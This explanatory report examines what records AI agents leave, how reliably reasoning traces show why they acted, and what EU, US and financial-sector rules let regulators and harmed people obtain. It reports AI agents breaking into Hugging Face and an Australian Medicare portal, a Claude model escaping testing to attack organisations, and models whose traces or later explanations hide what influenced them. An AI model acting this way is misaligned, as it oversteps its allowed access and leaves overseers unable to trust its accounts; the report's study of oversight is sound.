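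OpenAI found no sign that GPT-6 Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. A trace that shows no wrongdoing is therefore better evidence when the model can do the task only by reasoning in writing. A difficult fraud would be such a task, but a loan refusal probably would not.

### What a summary leaves out

All of this assumes that the overseer can read the raw trace. Customers of the leading commercial models usually get a summary at most. The baker's summary reads, "Compared cash flow with the lending policy and found that it fell short." This is accurate, but it omits the roadworks and the word "Close", which would have shown her that the decision was marginal.

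Li and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever a provider condenses a trace. The summary may leave out doubts, changes of direction and corrections, which help a reader judge how confident the model was. It may also make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was, or add claims that the trace does not support. Li and colleagues did not test any summaries, and outsiders can hardly do so while providers withhold the original traces. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a 2025 piece from Asimov's Addendum, noted that third parties had few tools for checking a summary against the full trace.

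Open-weight models give some idea of how much a reader can lose without the trace, because anyone can compare their traces with their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which a misleading hint influenced the model. In 55.4% of the cases where the trace acknowledged this influence, the final answer did not. In 11.8% of all influenced cases, neither the trace nor the answer mentioned the hint, so even the raw trace would not have revealed the influence. A good summary would presumably reveal more than the answer and less than the trace, but these figures don't measure how much.

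Summaries are sometimes missing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested GPT-6 Astra before release, had planned to rely on summaries to monitor the model during long simulated cyberattacks, but found that up to 80% of them were missing.

The bank also cannot make up for a missing trace by asking the model to explain itself later. In the experiments with inserted reasoning, the researchers asked the models afterwards about their changed answers. When the inserted reasoning was blatantly improper, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed its influence in only 5.1% of cases, and Qwen3-235B, which disclosed it most often, did so in 17.9%. With more plausible reasoning, the rates rose to 35.3% and about 71%. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* suggests that later explanations are least reliable when the original reasoning was most improper, which is when an investigator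 would most want one.

### From lead to proof

The least demanding use of a trace is as a lead. An auditor who reads the baker's trace knows to check whether the roadworks had ended and whether the agent had refused other applicants on closed streets. The trace is worth following up even if it doesn't faithfully show why the agent acted, because a wrong lead here wastes only an afternoon of the auditor's time.

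A trace can also corroborate other evidence. The bank still has the message in which the agent told a subagent to research trading conditions on Mill Street. The model wrote both the message and the trace, so they are not independent. But if the bank's software also logged a web search about the street before the refusal, the auditor has good evidence that the agent looked into the roadworks and took them into account.

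Proving that the roadworks caused the refusal is much harder. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) counts a factor as a cause only if the outcome occurs with it and would not have occurred without it. A trace describes a single run, in which the roadworks were present, so it cannot show what would have happened without them.

The bank could get better evidence by rerunning the application 30 times unchanged and 30 times with the roadworks removed. Suppose the agent refuses the loan 27 times with the roadworks and 12 times without. At least 15 of the 27 refusals, or 56%, would be due to the roadworks. The baker would probably have got her loan without the roadworks, but the bank could fairly reply that her cash flow was below its threshold and that the agent often refused her for that alone.

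Auditors need a way to report findings of such different strength. Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim based on a trace should list the links the claim depends on and mark each one as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their example, a university checks whether an AI tutor gives in to false claims of authority. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases, so the university may use it to flag similar answers. A simple rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the trace may have added nothing. But the university should not show students the trace as an account of how the tutor reached its answer, because nobody has established that it is one.

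An auditor who took this approach to the baker's file could mark the claim that the agent considered the roadworks as supported. The claim that the roadworks caused the refusal would have to stay marked as an assumption until someone did the reruns.

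## Which records must be kept, and which can regulators demand?

An auditor can rerun the baker's application only if the bank has kept her file, and a regulator can read the file only if a law allows it. In the European Union, the main such law is the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and is applying in stages. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the text after a major revision in July 2026.

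The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, grade students, decide on public benefits or assess a person's creditworthiness. The creditworthiness category covers only natural persons, which includes sole traders like the baker, so the bank's agent counts as high-risk when it assesses her. If she had applied through a limited company, the agent probably would not count as high-risk.

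### The AI Act's rules on logs

Three articles deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record "events" automatically throughout their lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, if it controls them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months.
- Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer.

The bank is probably both provider and deployer. Under the Act, a company that builds an AI system and uses it under its own name is the system's provider, even if it rents the model from someone else. Banks must also keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, which may mean keeping them for longer, though data protection law can shorten the period.

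Six months would have been long enough for the baker, who complained after three. But Article 18 requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for much longer, ten years. If the bank launched an agent in 2028 and kept only the minimum, an investigator in 2033 could read how the agent was designed to work but not what it had done to any applicant in its first year.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for systems like the bank's on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Cooley, another law firm, the main reason for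 the delay was that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready.

Some agents may be exempt for much longer. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already in use on the starting date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If the bank launched its loan agent in 2026 and did not significantly change its design, it might never have to keep logs under the Act. Banks do update their agents, but the Act leaves unclear whether replacing the rented model with a newer version counts as a significant design change.

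People can still ask for records during the delay. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a tutorial on AI evidence for lawyers, points out that lawsuits and investigations follow their own schedules. If a court orders the bank to produce its log in 2027, the bank can hand over only what it chose to keep.

### Does an "event" include a reasoning trace?

The Act does not define "event". Article 12 gives only the purposes of the log, which are to help identify situations where the system may present a risk, support monitoring once the system is on the market, and let deployers supervise its operation.

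A tool call is clearly an event, because it happens at a particular moment and the software can record it. A message to a subagent is also an event, and a change of plan probably is too. A reasoning trace is harder to classify.

The argument for including the reasoning trace rests on the log's purposes. If the bank's agent were turning people down because of where they live, it would put their fundamental rights at risk. A record of a credit bureau query would not reveal this, but a trace that mentioned Mill Street might.

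The argument against comes from the only detailed list in Article 12, which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. These systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. They don't have to log how the system arrived at the match. The list suggests that legislators were thinking of inputs, results and times, though it is a minimum for one type of system and does not rule out broader requirements for others. The Commission first proposed the list in 2021, before chatbots that write out their reasoning were in common use.

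Because the duties have not started, no court has had to interpret them. Article 12 will probably cover tool calls, inputs and outputs, and perhaps plans, but companies will probably not have to log full reasoning traces unless a standard or a court ruling requires it.

Even if traces did count as logs, the bank might comply by storing an encrypted file it cannot read. Both retention duties cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and the bank controls the file but not the key. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The bank could use this to ask for readable traces, but the model company could reply that the Act does not require them.

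A technical standard could settle much of this in practice. The ISO/IEC 24970 logging standard entered its final draft ballot on 28 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. At that stage, national standards bodies vote on the text but can no longer make technical changes. Approval alone would not make it part of EU law. The AI Act presumes compliance only for companies that follow a "harmonised" standard. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal.

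ComplexDiscovery gives an example of what even a standard log could miss. A company may record which employee approved an agent's action but not how long the employee looked at it first, so the company can't prove that the employee considered the action before approving it.

### What European authorities can demand

Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce the Act. For a bank's credit system this is normally the financial supervisor. Articles 21 and 74 give it access to three kinds of material, on increasingly strict conditions:

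- The provider must open the automatic logs it controls if the supervisor gives reasons for its request.
- The provider must give "full access" to technical documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, as far as the supervisor needs them for its work.
- The supervisor can have the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found that documents and tests are not enough.

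Reasoning traces are not on this list. If a trace counts as a log, the supervisor can get it with a reasoned request. Otherwise, the supervisor could try the EU's general product-safety powers, which it also has under Article 74. They let it require relevant documents, data and information on a product's compliance, in any format. This is broad enough to cover a trace in the bank's files, though companies may contest that.

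Article 74 has applied since August 2026, but the supervisor has little to inspect for now because the duties to create the logs and documentation do not begin until December 2027.

Another difficulty is that the model company may have the information the supervisor needs. Under Article 75(3), a supervisor that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can turn to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office can compel the model company to answer and must pass on what is relevant within 30 days. This might be the most direct way to get the baker's trace decrypted, but the model company could object that one customer's trace is information about a loan, not about the model.

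The AI Office's powers are wider. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that the office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Before then, companies could decline to cooperate. The news agency Agence Europe quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying that information requests and access to models would "become mandatory" in August. It also reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

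Article 91 lets the Commission request a model provider's documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. This could include activity logs, reasoning traces and staff emails. A provider that refuses, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, because without reliable information the office cannot judge whether providers are meeting their obligations.

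Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself if the information it has received is not enough, or if it is investigating a risk on an EU-wide scale. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction. It can also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. To keep the evaluation confidential, it can make the provider switch off logging of the Commission's tests. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules date from 10 August 2026.

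The Commission can ask to read raw reasoning traces if a provider's engineers can read them, even though the regulation's list of access types does not mention reasoning traces.

However, these traces would come from the Commission's new tests. To find out what an agent did in an incident last June, the Commission would have to request the records from that time under Article 91, and they might no longer exist. Neither article lets the Commission order a model provider to preserve records.

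The Omnibus added such a power for some AI systems. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can order a company to retain all the data and documents the office considers necessary to check compliance. This power covers systems whose developer also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's Codex, and AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Companies that disobey the office's decisions face fines. If they withhold information that it has formally ordered them to provide, it can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These rules don't cover the bank's agent because the bank rents its model from another company.

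An authority that obtains records must protect any trade secrets in them, ask only for what is strictly necessary and delete the data when it no longer needs them. National equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can get documents through the supervisor. The baker cannot get documents this way, but she can complain to the supervisor, and Article 86 entitles her to an explanation.

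### Incident reports in the United States

In the United States, the laws aimed at the most advanced AI developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

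The report must give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved the company's internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer does not have to attach a log or a trace. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53's retention rule covers safety frameworks, which large developers must publish. If they redact anything, they must keep the unredacted text for five years.

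The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a database but hurt nobody could fall outside this definition.

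New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that it will apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. Like California's law, the RAISE Act is mainly a reporting law. New York regulators will learn of incidents sooner than California's, where companies have 15 days to report, but the shorter deadline may mean that reports contain less evidence.

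Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, comes closest to providing access to the underlying records. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Auditors would almost certainly need to read some internal records to check whether a company follows its own safety rules, but the state presumably would not see those records. An annual audit is also a poor way to reconstruct a single incident, because the logs may be gone by the time the auditor arrives.

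None of the three laws seems to give a regulator a routine right to read an agent's records. State attorneys general who suspect a violation can still use their general powers to demand documents, either by subpoena or through disclosure in a lawsuit. These can include plans and reasoning traces, if the company still has them.

### What financial firms already keep

Financial regulators have long had to decide how much internal paperwork firms must keep. Their rules suggest what similar duties for AI agents might look like.

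Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep communications about their business, including internal memos, for three years. They must keep ledgers and other core financial records for six years. Electronic records must be either impossible to alter or stored with an audit trail that shows each change, when it happened and who made it. The SEC can require firms to provide legible copies promptly. If an outside company stores the records, it must generally promise the SEC in writing not to obstruct an inspection.

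A similar promise from model companies would solve the problem of encrypted traces. If a trace from a broker-dealer's agent counted as a record, the firm could not satisfy the SEC with a file that only the model company could read.

It is unclear whether a reasoning trace counts as a record that a firm must keep. *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), a discussion between lawyers and a compliance specialist, says that regulators apply their existing rules to AI. A firm has to keep what its chatbot writes to members of the public because those messages count as communications. Something an AI system produces as part of a compliance process may be a record because it is evidence of that process, but a draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be. For agents that work only inside the firm, the guidance is weak and practices vary. Some firms keep the data for longer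 in case a regulator later asks for it.

An agent's message to a subagent looks much like an internal memo. But Diana and colleagues note that, except for communications, record-keeping rules usually cover the final document and not every version of it. On that view, a firm might have to keep the message "Find out about trading conditions on Mill Street" but not the reasoning that led to it.

European rules on algorithmic trading cover systems that are more like AI agents. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, firms that use high-frequency trading algorithms must keep a chronological record of every order for five years. The record identifies the person or algorithm responsible for the decision. Firms must also record each material change to their software, including who made it and who approved it. Financial supervisors can inspect these records and demand a description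 of the trading strategy, its limits and its tests.

Under MiFID II, firms must keep records of cancelled orders as well as completed ones. Supervisors have good reason to want these records, since a trader can manipulate prices by placing orders and withdrawing them before anyone accepts. Cancelled orders are somewhat like an agent's abandoned plans, but they have already reached the market, where other traders could react to them, while the bank's unsent offer of €25,000 never left a temporary workspace. MiFID II also does not require a written reason for each order, so it offers no precedent for reasoning traces.

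Financial auditing provides the closest human precedent. In 2001, staff at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its audit client Enron, an energy company that soon collapsed. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Auditors of companies listed in the United States must now keep the notes, calculations, memos and correspondence behind each audit opinion for seven years. These working papers must be detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the case to understand the work and see who did it. Once the file is complete, auditors may not remove anything from it, and they must give a date, a name and a reason for anything they add. The SEC and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises audit firms, can both inspect the papers.

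Even under this regime, auditors can usually throw away superseded drafts and notes that reflect "incomplete or preliminary thinking", as the SEC explained when it adopted its retention rule in 2003. But they must keep any draft or note that contains information about a significant matter that is inconsistent with their final conclusion.

A similar rule would have required the bank to save the draft that offered the baker €25,000, because that draft is inconsistent with the refusal. The rule might also have covered the note that the agent had estimated her December accounts, but it would not have covered an early version of the refusal letter with a spelling mistake.

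The rule would be harder to apply to an agent. Human auditors know what they concluded and can recognise a note that contradicts it. An agent may write thousands of notes and drafts in a day, and the bank would need another program to sort them. That program would make mistakes, so keeping all the notes and drafts for a while might be cheaper. The precedent is also limited for affected people. Auditors show their working papers to regulators and sometimes to courts, but investors who relied on the audit have no general right to read them.

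| Rule | Records | Minimum period | Who can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Automatic logs of "events" | Six months | National supervisor, or the AI Office for some systems |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Business communications | Three years | SEC and other securities regulators |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Core financial records | Six years | SEC and other securities regulators |
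| MiFID II, high-frequency trading | Every order, including cancelled ones | Five years | National financial supervisor |
| US audit rules | Working papers, including significant material that contradicts the conclusion | Seven years | PCAOB and SEC |

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office began using its new powers within weeks. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that by 1 September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, as a step before any formal investigation.

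Two incidents from the summer are harder cases. In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. She did not say whether the office had asked for transcripts or reasoning traces.

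By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January.

The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply, because both incidents happened during tests and Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

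There are at least three replies to this. The first is that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents attacked real companies. This reply is weakened by the Act's use of that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, not for accidents. The second reply is better, but it depends on which model was being tested. The Next Web reported that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in included OpenAI's flagship model, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU at the time, OpenAI could not easily describe the test as pre-release. Third, Stanciuc mentions an argument that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then examine how the company manages the risks of the models it sells, using the escape as evidence.

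Article 91 lets the Commission demand only information that it needs to assess compliance with the Act, so if the exemption applies, the Commission cannot demand the records of the test. Companies often test their most capable agents before release, so under a broad exemption regulators would have to rely on them to volunteer information about some of the most dangerous incidents.

The case also shows that regulators' access to records depends on what a company chooses to keep. The formal requests came about three months after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had saved most of the transcripts, but if it had deleted its test logs after 30 days, the Commission could have demanded them in October and received nothing.

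### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported in November that the prime minister had called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Australia's data breach law puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the personal information, which in a case like this would be the government or a contractor, not the company whose agent got in. A health agency cannot report a breach it has not noticed. For about three months, OpenAI was free to decide which records to keep, and nobody in the government knew there were any to ask for.

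The American state laws might not have helped. If the effects were as minor as the prime minister suggested, the breach would probably not be a critical safety incident under SB 53, unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that increased catastrophic risk. Even if it qualified, the report would have gone to officials in California, who have no duty under SB 53 to inform Australia.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes any breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which could cover unauthorised access to health data. Article 73 gives providers of high-risk systems at most 15 days to report such an incident, 10 if someone has died and 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. But a general-purpose agent that accesses a health portal without authorisation may not count as a high-risk system, because that depends mainly on what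 the provider intends it for.

Article 73 also requires a provider, after a serious incident, to tell the authorities before it alters the AI system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The rule does not mention logs, so a company could leave the agent unchanged and still let the record of what it did in the portal expire on schedule.

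## What can a person harmed by an agent obtain?

The bank has shown the baker only the refusal letter, and unlike a regulator, she cannot fine it for withholding the agent's records. She can try to get the rest of her file in two main ways: by asking the bank for it under data protection law, or by suing and asking a court to order disclosure.

### The explanation the bank owes her

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, and the organisation normally has a month to answer. Article 15(1)(h) also lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that a computer made alone and that had legal or similarly serious effects on them. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, which is almost exactly what happened to the baker.

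If a bank employee had made the final decision, the bank could argue that Article 15(1)(h) didn't apply. That argument would be weak if the employee approved whatever the agent recommended. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading case on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. When she asked the credit agency for the reasons, it gave her a score that suggested very good credit and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

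The Court held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different data.

This means the baker probably can't use Article 15(1)(h) to demand the reasoning trace, which is closer to a description of every step than to a concise explanation. But the refusal letter isn't enough either, because it leaves out how close she came to the bank's threshold and the fact that the agent had considered the roadworks.

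The words "actually applied" are a problem for the bank, because even the reasoning trace may not show what its agent applied. Rerunning the application with and without the roadworks would give the bank better evidence. It could then tell the baker how much the roadworks mattered, which is the kind of explanation the Court had in mind. The judgment does not require reruns, but it rules out complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation.

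The credit agency had also argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, where disclosure would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled out such blanket exclusions. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person can see.

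This route can also be slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025.

### Is the reasoning trace her personal data?

Article 15 also entitles the baker to a copy of her personal data, which may be more useful to her than the right to an explanation. In a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF, the Court held that people can have extracts from documents, or even whole documents, if they need them to exercise their rights effectively. Whether this covers the trace depends on whether the trace is personal data, which means information relating to an identifiable person. Two earlier rulings support different answers.

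In *YS and Others* (C-141/12, 2014), applicants for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see the "minute", an internal document in which a case officer sets out the facts and legal analysis behind a draft decision. The Court held that the facts about each applicant were personal data but the legal analysis was not, because an applicant cannot check its accuracy in the way they can check a date of birth. The Court added that data protection law does not give people a general right to see administrative documents.

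In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam asked for his marked script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and the comments gave the examiner's opinion of his performance. The right of access did not cover the exam questions, and he could not use the right to correct personal data to change his wrong answers.

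A reasoning trace looks like the minute in *YS*. It is an internal text, written before the decision, that applies general rules to one person's case. Much of what the baker's trace contains, though, is closer to the examiner's comments:

| Passage in the trace | Closest comparison | Her personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| "Cash flow covers repayments 1.2 times" | The facts about the applicant in *YS* | Yes |
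| "policy asks for 1.25" | The exam questions in *Nowak* | Probably not |
| "Close." | The examiner's comments in *Nowak* | Probably |
| "Mill Street keeps being closed for roadworks, so sales could fall." | The examiner's comments in *Nowak* | Probably |
| "Decline." | The examiner's comments in *Nowak* | Probably |

The roadworks passage is the strongest case for access. It makes a judgment about her business that she could show to be out of date, and the right exists partly so that people can find such errors. The bank could reply that the whole trace applies its lending policy to her, as the minute applied immigration law to the applicants. That reply seems less convincing for a passage that predicts her sales than for one that interprets the policy. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also helps her a little, because it confirms that the GDPR covers personal data that a company generates itself.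 But none of these rulings concerned text written by a language model, so *Nowak* is only an analogy.

If the trace is her personal data, sending her the encrypted file would not satisfy the GDPR, which requires an intelligible answer. A provider that processes data for the bank must help it answer access requests as far as possible, so the bank could ask the provider to decrypt the trace. The provider might object that its traces are trade secrets, and the dispute would then go to the authority or a court, as CK's did.

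The baker would not have to say why she wanted the data. In *FT v DW* (2023), a patient who suspected errors in his dental treatment asked for his records so that he could hold the dentist liable, and the Court held that he could have a first copy free of charge. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data, which would limit this right. A request covers only data that still exists, so she could not use the GDPR to recover the draft that offered her €25,000.

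### A second right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation from the deployer. The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that assess creditworthiness. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision.

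Unlike Article 15(1)(h), Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. If a loan officer had considered the agent's recommendation before refusing the loan, the baker might have no right to an explanation under the GDPR but could have one under the AI Act. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right.

According to ComplexDiscovery, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, even though the logging duties have not started. The July 2026 amendments postponed duties in Chapter III, so they did not delay Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

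The bank has two arguments that it owes no explanation yet. The first is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is itself in Chapter III. The baker could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which anyone can consult. The second argument is better. The exemption in Article 111 for systems already in use refers to the whole Act, not just to the logging duties. A bank that launched its agent in 2026 might therefore owe no explanation unless it later changed the agent's design significantly.

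Even if the right is fully in force, it covers only an explanation, not the records behind it. Until the logging duties start, a bank could have to explain a decision without being required under the Act to keep the evidence that would show whether the explanation was true.

### Suing for the records in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the GDPR that would let the baker ask for her whole file. Lenders generally have to give applicants the main reasons for refusing credit, but anyone who wants the records behind those reasons will usually have to sue.

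Once a federal lawsuit is under way, each side can demand documents from the other through a process called discovery. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure mainly requires that the material be relevant to a claim or defence and that the request be proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, courts consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help to resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit.

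The baker's own file would pass easily because it is central to her claim, it costs little to copy and only the bank has it. The traces for every other small-business applicant would be harder to get. They would hardly be relevant if she claimed only that the bank had misread her accounts. If she claimed that the agent marked down applicants from certain streets, she would need at least a sample of those traces, and the bank would probably argue over how large the sample should be.

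The rules also limit discovery to documents in the other side's "possession, custody, or control". American courts disagree about what control means. Some ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the document, and others whether it could get the document in practice. A log on a vendor's server would normally count if the bank's contract let the bank download it. The raw trace is more doubtful, because the provider's standard terms may give the bank no right to the readable text. The baker could then send the provider a subpoena, which is a demand to someone who is not a party to the case. ComplexDiscovery notes that the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, restricts what litigants can get directly from such providers. What she can obtain may therefore depend on terms the bank agreed to before she applied for a loan.

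A company must also preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it loses records because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be replaced, a court can order measures to make up for the harm. The court can impose the most severe measures, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, only if it finds that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. If the bank deleted the baker's log on its ordinary 30-day schedule before she complained, it would probably face no penalty. She should therefore complain in writing as soon as she can and ask the bank to keep everything.

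### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

The largest dispute so far over disclosing AI records is in a group of copyright cases that *The New York Times*, other news organisations and authors have brought against OpenAI in New York. The plaintiffs want ChatGPT's output logs as evidence that it reproduces their work.

The plaintiffs in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* first had to stop OpenAI from deleting the logs. The issue came up in January 2025, and in May Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. ComplexDiscovery reports that a narrower, negotiated arrangement later replaced this order.

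The next dispute was over which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. Anderson Kill's *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute* (2025) describes the material as 20 million anonymised consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size, but wanted to search it and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million.

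OpenAI (2025) objected that the order would expose millions of people's private chats for almost no benefit. It said the plaintiffs themselves accepted that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or between 200 and 1,200, might support their claim of word-for-word copying.

District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection on 5 January 2026. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found the magistrate judge's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". The National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) calls the result a significant victory for the plaintiffs. Conversations that contained none of the plaintiffs' work could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair, because they show what people use ChatGPT for.

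In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, which Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe as recently discovered. These may be more useful to the plaintiffs than the first batch because, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), they date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles.

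By July the news organisations were asking the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of having spent two years misrepresenting its ability to search its logs and training data. The news organisations say an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicts the company's earlier statements.

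There was much less conflict over the logs in a similar case, *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. In a letter to the New York court, OpenAI (2025) wrote that Anthropic had itself offered 5 million prompt-output pairs without filtering them for relevance, so the judge never had to decide whether to order wholesale production. OpenAI had an interest in playing down the case as a precedent. If its account is right, *Concord* shows that AI companies can produce logs on this scale, but it is little guide to when a court will order them to.

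Neither case would help the baker much. The plaintiffs in New York include some of the largest news organisations in the United States, which can afford to litigate for years and analyse millions of files. The logs record chatbot conversations, not an agent's plans or raw reasoning traces. The rulings do suggest that if a company can anonymise its AI records, a court will not reject a request for them just because they are numerous or contain other people's data.

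### When the prompt is the evidence

*Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell* concerns a much smaller set of records. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing companies linked to Shell over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. Its expert witness, the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes, had to find relevant material among the documents the companies had produced. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a research assistant ran the documents through OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that Oreskes testified she had used "AI as a sieve" to identify those that could be relevant to a particular question.

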